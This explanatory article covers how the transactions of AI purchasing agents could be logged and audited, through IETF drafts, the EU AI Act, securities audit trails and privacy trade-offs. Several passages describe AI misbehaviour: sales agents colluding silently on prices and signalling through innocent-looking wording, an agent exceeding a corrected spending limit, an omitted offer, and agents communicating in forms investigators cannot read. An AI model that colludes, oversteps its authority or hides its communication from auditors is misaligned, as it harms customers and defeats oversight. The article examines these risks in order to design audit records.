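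Most orders for office chairs would not need all these safeguards. The architecture lets a company use attestation, a transparency log, both or neither, depending on how strong the evidence must be. In the simplest version, each agent keeps its own records and sends copies to the other agent over their existing connection. If the dealer later produced a different version of the order, the firm could show the copy that the dealer had signed at the time. This requires more trust in the two companies than an independent store would, but two small businesses could probably afford it.

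### The AUDIT meeting in November

The IETF hasn't adopted any of this. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a meeting in May that could have led to a working group. Pam Dingle of Microsoft was the third proponent. The request listed existing IETF methods for login, attestation and transparency logs, and named the record format as the only entirely new part. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, according to Kühlewind's filing history.

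The draft charter circulated that May in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (Birkholz, 2026) would limit the group to technical building blocks. The group would produce an architecture, record formats, additions to existing protocols and advice on using them. The charter explicitly excludes writing auditing policies or compliance rules. The group could therefore define how a record shows an approval, but could not require the architecture firm to keep such a record.

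The proponents got their meeting in San Francisco, during the IETF's week of 14 to 20 November. The agenda set aside 90 minutes and allowed no presentations of specific solutions. Kühlewind was to open with an overview of how auditing differs from ordinary logging. Jonathan Rosenberg, one of the people behind agentproto, was due to speak about ordinary users, and other speakers would cover companies' cloud systems and recordings of speech and text. Half an hour of open discussion about the charter would follow, then ten minutes of questions to the room.

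As of early December, the answers to those questions do not appear to be public, and neither does any decision to form a working group. Even a large majority in the room would not have been enough to create the group, as the proponents of agentproto found in July.

Two other drafts cover neighbouring ground:

| Draft | Use in a dispute about the chairs | Latest known version |
|---|---|---|
| Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture | Connects the manager's approval to the order across both companies | September 2026 |
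| Birkholz and colleagues' conversation records | Preserves one conversation, including tool calls and written reasoning, in a signed common format | August 2026 |
| *Confidential Agent Messaging* | Proves what the other side's agent asserted, while hiding it from intermediaries | August 2026 |

Birkholz worked on the first two, and the architecture names the conversation format as its main candidate for recording dialogue between a user and an agent. The conversation draft is also meant to translate different vendors' existing logs into one format, so that an investigator would not have to learn each vendor's layout.

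*Confidential Agent Messaging* (2026) argues that today's protocols protect the connection and check who is calling, but give the recipient no lasting proof of what the other side asserted. The draft would put each A2A message in a signed envelope with a stated purpose and an expiry date, and encrypt it from one agent to the other. All three documents are Internet-Drafts, so companies that build on them now may have to rebuild later.

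### What a good record gives away

A complete record of a purchase also reveals a great deal about the buyer. Flanagan compares someone who visits several airline websites with someone who tells an agent to find a flight. The instructions might mention a medical condition, a maximum price and a job interview that the traveller's employer mustn't know about. No single company needs all of this information, but an audit trail of the whole request could combine it.

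The chair records have the same problem on a smaller scale. The dealer must not see the delegation record, because it contains the 9,000-euro limit. But even from the five headers, the dealer can learn that a person approved the order and that person's role. In a longer chain, the headers would reveal every earlier participant and the project's approximate size.

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest several protections. At the border between two companies, a meaningless code could replace the list of names, and only the sender would keep the key. Different services could receive different codes for the same user, so that they couldn't link their records of that user. Sensitive records could be encrypted so that only a chosen auditor could read them. A transparency log could hold only a message's fingerprint, while the text stayed with the company.

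A fingerprint can reveal a short message, because short messages are easy to guess. If the log held the plain hash of "We accept 8,400 euros", a competitor could hash the same sentence with every whole price up to 9,000 euros and look for a match, which would take a laptop well under a second. Adding a long random number to the message before hashing it prevents this, as long as the number stays secret.

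These protections also make investigations harder. If only the architecture firm can translate the code into "office manager", an auditor who suspects the firm has to rely on it for the translation. The firm could deposit the key with an independent auditing service, but that service would then know who buys what from whom. If the service worked for several furniture dealers, it would also hold all of their private quotes, the same collection of data that can turn a shared pricing agent into the hub of a cartel.

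Encryption stops criminals from reading the order on its way to Turin, but it also stops investigators. Even if an investigator had recorded all the traffic between the two companies, the companies themselves couldn't decrypt it, because modern web encryption discards the keys for each connection. Readable evidence exists only where an agent, or a service working for it, stored the text before encrypting it or after decrypting it.

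### Messages in no human language

People may be unable to understand a file even if it is complete, signed and readable. Facebook researchers saw an early form of this in 2017, when they trained two programs to negotiate over books, hats and balls. When the programs practised against each other with no reward for writing proper English, they drifted into phrases like "balls have zero to me to me". The phrases had some use in the bargaining, but a reader could only guess at their meaning. The researchers solved this by keeping one side's language fixed.

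Agents can also agree on compact codes, such as `40;8400;1`. An audit store would have to keep the definitions of these codes as well as the messages, as it would with Agora's conventions.

Some research systems go further and let one model pass its internal numbers directly to another, which can be faster and lose less information than writing sentences. A2A can carry raw data, so two agents could exchange such numbers while complying with the protocol. The hash chain would protect them, and the log would issue a receipt. But an investigator would have no text to read, and somebody would have to run the same version of the receiving model to find out what the numbers did. The vendor may have retired that version.

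A rule could require agents to state any offer, acceptance or spending limit in plain language or in defined fields, whatever else they sent. An auditor could then check these statements against the goods and the payment. The rule wouldn't reveal an agreement hidden elsewhere, such as in innocent-looking wording that two sales agents understood as a signal to keep their prices at 210 euros.

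## Who may demand the records, and what must be kept?

Authorities already have broad powers to demand agents' messages, but companies have only narrow and vague duties to keep them, so an inspector may find that the messages were not kept. If the French competition authority suspects that the furniture dealer's sales agent and its rivals' agents are keeping prices high, it can ask its Italian counterpart to inspect the dealer's offices in Turin and copy business records, whether on paper or on a server. Tax inspectors can demand the invoice for the 40 chairs, and a court can order either company to produce evidence in a lawsuit.

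Some older laws may cover some of the purchase records. Italy's Civil Code, from 1942, requires the dealer to keep for ten years the invoices, letters and telegrams it sends and receives. French law requires the architecture firm to keep the documents behind its accounts for ten years too. A court might well treat the message "We accept 8,400 euros" as the equivalent of a telegram. These laws would be harder to apply to the office manager's spending limit or approval, which never left the firm's own software.

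### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, and monitor it after it goes on sale and in daily use. The company that builds the system largely decides which events to record.

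Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the company that uses the system in its work. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month period. If an AI vendor runs a firm's agent on its own servers, the vendor probably controls most of the logs. A supervisory authority can demand a provider's logs if it gives reasons. A large company that fails to keep its logs can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

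These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

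Even then, the chair purchase would probably fall outside the rules, because Annex III covers uses such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, but not buying furniture. If the office manager asked the same agent to shortlist job applicants, the firm would need to keep logs. It might also take on the provider's duties, because it would have used a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose. The size of an order makes no difference, so the Act would not require logs for an agent's purchase of 40 lorries either.

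The Act specifies the minimum contents of logs only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished company compliance guide, wrongly presents this list as the minimum for every high-risk system.

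Logs usually record inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that these records aren't enough where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or supervision that nobody really carried out. This is a sensible reading of the Act's purposes, but Article 12 doesn't mention delegation, so a company could plausibly claim that its log complies even if it doesn't show who approved an action.

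Six months is also short for a commercial dispute. Under the UN convention on international sales, which normally covers a sale between French and Italian businesses, a buyer can have up to two years to report a hidden defect. If the chairs' arms started to break after 14 months, a log kept only for the AI Act's minimum period could already have been deleted.

### The record of a share order

Financial regulators demand far more detail. The EU's MiFID II rules on investment services and a companion regulation require investment firms to keep data on every order and transaction for five years, and to report each completed transaction to the authorities by the end of the next working day. The report format introduced in 2018 has 65 fields, including price, quantity, time, buyer and seller. Other fields, which A2A lacks, identify who within the firm made the investment decision and who carried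 it out. If a computer program did either, the firm enters a code for that program.

The EU rules also limit how far a company's clock may differ from Coordinated Universal Time, the world standard. The limit is 100 microseconds for high-frequency trading, one millisecond for most other electronic trading and one second for trades agreed by voice.

Accurate clocks would matter in the chair purchase too. The manager approved the order at 09:11:00, and the agent placed it at 09:12:30. If the dealer's clock was two minutes slow, the dealer's log would show the order arriving at 09:10:30, before the approval. An investigator who combined the two companies' logs could conclude that the agent had acted without permission. A tolerance of one second would prevent this mistake, and ordinary servers can easily meet it.

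The United States goes further and collects orders from the whole stock market in one database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build it. Two years earlier, investigators had taken almost five months to publish an explanation of the "flash crash", in which share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes.

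The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how the system works. Exchanges and brokers report when they receive an order, pass it on, change it, cancel it or carry it out. Suppose a broker sends half of a customer's order to an exchange and the other half to a second broker. Each company has its own number for the order, and the CAT's operator joins these numbers in a "daisy chain" under a single ID. The sender and the recipient both report, so the operator can compare their accounts. The reports then follow this timetable, in US Eastern Time:

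1. By 8 a.m. on the day after the trade, exchanges and brokers send in their data.
2. By noon, the operator tells them about errors.
3. By 8 a.m. on the second day, regulators can see the raw data.
4. By 8 a.m. on the third day, exchanges and brokers must send their corrections.
5. By 8 a.m. on the sixth day, regulators get the corrected data, with each order's steps joined together.

The table compares the three sets of rules.

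| | AI Act, high-risk systems | EU securities rules | US Consolidated Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to record | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Every order and transaction | Every step of every order |
| Who made the decision | Not specified for most systems | The person or program within the firm | A code for the customer, without a name |
| Clock accuracy | Not specified | 100 microseconds to 1 second | 50 milliseconds for most brokers' clocks, 1 second for manual orders |
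| How authorities get the data | On request | Transactions automatically, orders on request | Automatically, by the second day after the trade |
| How long to keep it | At least 6 months | 5 years | 3 years |

Even the CAT lacks a common message format. Companies may send data in several formats, which the operator has to convert. The SEC has asked whether everyone should use an existing standard such as FIX.

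### What it costs to collect everything

In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. After the SEC relaxed some processing and storage requirements, the 2026 budget fell to about $156 million, still almost three times the 2016 estimate.

Most of the overrun seems to come from the volume of data. The original plan was based on about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. At that volume, the 2026 budget is about $1 per million events, compared with nearly $4 per million records in the original plan. These figures exclude what brokers spend on preparing their reports. A database of agents' messages could exceed its budget in the same way, because an agent can ask a hundred dealers for a quote almost as easily as it can ask one.

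The companies have also fought over who pays for the CAT. A federal appeals court threw out its funding arrangement in July 2025, and brokers' representatives are challenging the replacement.

The dispute over privacy is more fundamental. The SEC originally wanted the CAT to hold customers' social security numbers, birth dates, names and addresses, but it dropped these requirements in stages between 2020 and January 2026. A broker now converts a customer's social security number into a code, and a separate part of the CAT converts that code again. Regulators can follow one customer's trades across several brokers, but they have to ask a broker for the customer's name.

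This protects the central database, though the personal data still exists elsewhere. Regulators usually request names through an older system called electronic blue sheets. One commenter told the SEC that a single reply there could contain hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers. Splitting the data between two places makes mass surveillance harder, but both places need good security.

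Removing the names didn't satisfy the CAT's strongest critics. SEC Commissioner Peirce (2026), in *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns*, called the CAT "expensive, contentious, and perilous to privacy". She defends people's right "to participate in the market unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection*. CEI, a free-market think tank, argues that the CAT exceeds the SEC's legal powers.

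On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed repealing Rule 613, which created the CAT, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The proposal would keep the database, but the SEC would own and run it with money from Congress, and exchanges and brokers would still report substantially the same data, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). They would also have to check their clocks before the market opened and keep the results for three years. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

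SIFMA, the securities industry's trade group, had asked for much of this. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames the current structure for insular decisions and cost overruns. The proposal responds well to complaints about money and management, but it does much less for anyone who objects to collecting the data at all, because a government agency would own it.

### Half the exchange in Lyon, half in Turin

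The CAT works because every exchange and broker that reports to it is under the SEC's authority. No single authority supervises every company with an agent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) examined this problem for Australia's industry department. Their framework distinguishes agents that belong to one organisation, agents that meet under shared rules (as in a marketplace), and agents that meet on the open internet. The agents in the chair purchase are in the last group, because the two companies had not dealt with each other before and no marketplace connected them.

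One of the framework's examples shows why an investigator needs records from both sides. A company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. While the agent is negotiating, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller's log would contain an ordinary order from an authorised agent. An investigator would need the buyer's records to see that the limit had changed, and the seller's to confirm what information its agent had when it accepted the order.

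| Duty | What one company can do | What companies must settle together | State of the proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a log | Record its own agent's actions | How signed records from different companies fit together | Reid and colleagues propose this for agents under shared rules. Kühlewind and Birkholz have drafted an architecture at the IETF. |
| Identify who is responsible | Name the owner of its own agents | Whose identity certificates strangers should trust | Standards exist, but no widely trusted issuer does. |
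| Define an order | Define the word in its own software | What "place order" or "authorise payment" means to both sides | Reid and colleagues propose a shared vocabulary in the participants' agreement. |
| Report failures | Investigate its own | When to warn other companies | Reid and colleagues propose compulsory reporting among participants. |
| Stop a failure that spreads | Switch off its own agents | Who may halt services on several platforms | No standards body has brought the operators together. |

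A marketplace could put most of these duties into its contract and exclude anyone who refused, but on the open internet nobody can compel a company to join. Agents also lack an issuer of identities, a role the framework compares to that of Let's Encrypt, the non-profit service that made website certificates free and almost universal. It suggests that a government-funded standards body might be best placed to start a similar service for agents, but finds that none has. The framework identifies these gaps without recommending policy, and the Australian government hasn't committed to acting on it.

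Demands for records are also harder to handle when they cross borders. Since August 2026, judicial authorities in one EU country have been able to order many online service providers in another to hand over data, normally within ten days. But these orders are only for criminal cases, so they don't help a consumer authority or an architecture firm with broken chairs. If the agents run on American vendors' servers, American prosecutors with a warrant may be able to get the messages wherever the vendor stores them. A company could then face an American order to disclose data that EU law restricts it from sending abroad.

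### The argument over wider access

Supporters of wider access can point out that narrow records omit useful evidence. Blue sheets contain only completed trades, so investigators can't use them to detect spoofing, in which a trader places orders and cancels them to mislead others about demand. Investigators use the CAT's records of cancellations instead. Similarly, in the chair purchase, if the law required a record only of completed purchases, nobody would find the 8,000-euro offer that the firm's AI vendor left out.

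Some harm can be seen only by an authority that compares many companies. In another of the framework's examples, several sellers' agents learn separately that rivals match every price cut, and they all settle on high prices. They never discuss this, so their messages contain nothing incriminating, but a marketplace could detect the pattern from the prices. This is a good argument for giving an authority prices from many sellers, but not for giving it everything that customers tell their agents.

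The main objection to wider access is that a record made for one investigation can serve many other purposes. The SEC has asked how to stop officials from using the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to target someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus". Businesses also have reasons for secrecy, since a file of every dealer's quotes would expose the dealers' pricing rules and be very useful to a cartel.

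In 2014 the EU Court of Justice struck down a directive that required telecoms companies to store records of everyone's calls and messages, though not their contents. The Court applied similar reasoning in a 2022 case about insider dealing. French law had required telecoms companies to keep everyone's connection data for a year, and the country's financial regulator had used some of it. The Court held that the EU's market abuse laws didn't justify storing the whole population's data in case an investigator needed it.

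Investment firms must still record their own orders, because that duty covers regulated companies' business rather than everyone's communications. By the same reasoning, a law requiring companies to keep a short record of their agents' purchases would probably survive in court. A court would be much more likely to strike down a law requiring AI vendors to store every user's conversations with an agent.

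As a compromise, the two companies would keep the records, and an authority would request them when it had grounds for suspicion. This would avoid a central database and be enough for most disputes over a single purchase. It would be much less useful against silent price-fixing, because the authority would first need a reason to suspect particular companies.

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Nobody has good figures on how often agents exceed their authority, or on what logging would cost a small furniture dealer. The SEC has asked whether reports from both sides are more accurate than reports from one. Researchers could test that, and also how easily an outsider can work out who is behind a code.

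Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. People who share Peirce's principle would object to a central record of purchases even if it were free, secure and useful for catching cartels. Others think that a company which lets software make binding deals with strangers should accept inspection as a condition of doing business. They also disagree about whether a missing record should count against the customer who can't prove what happened or the company that chose not to keep it.
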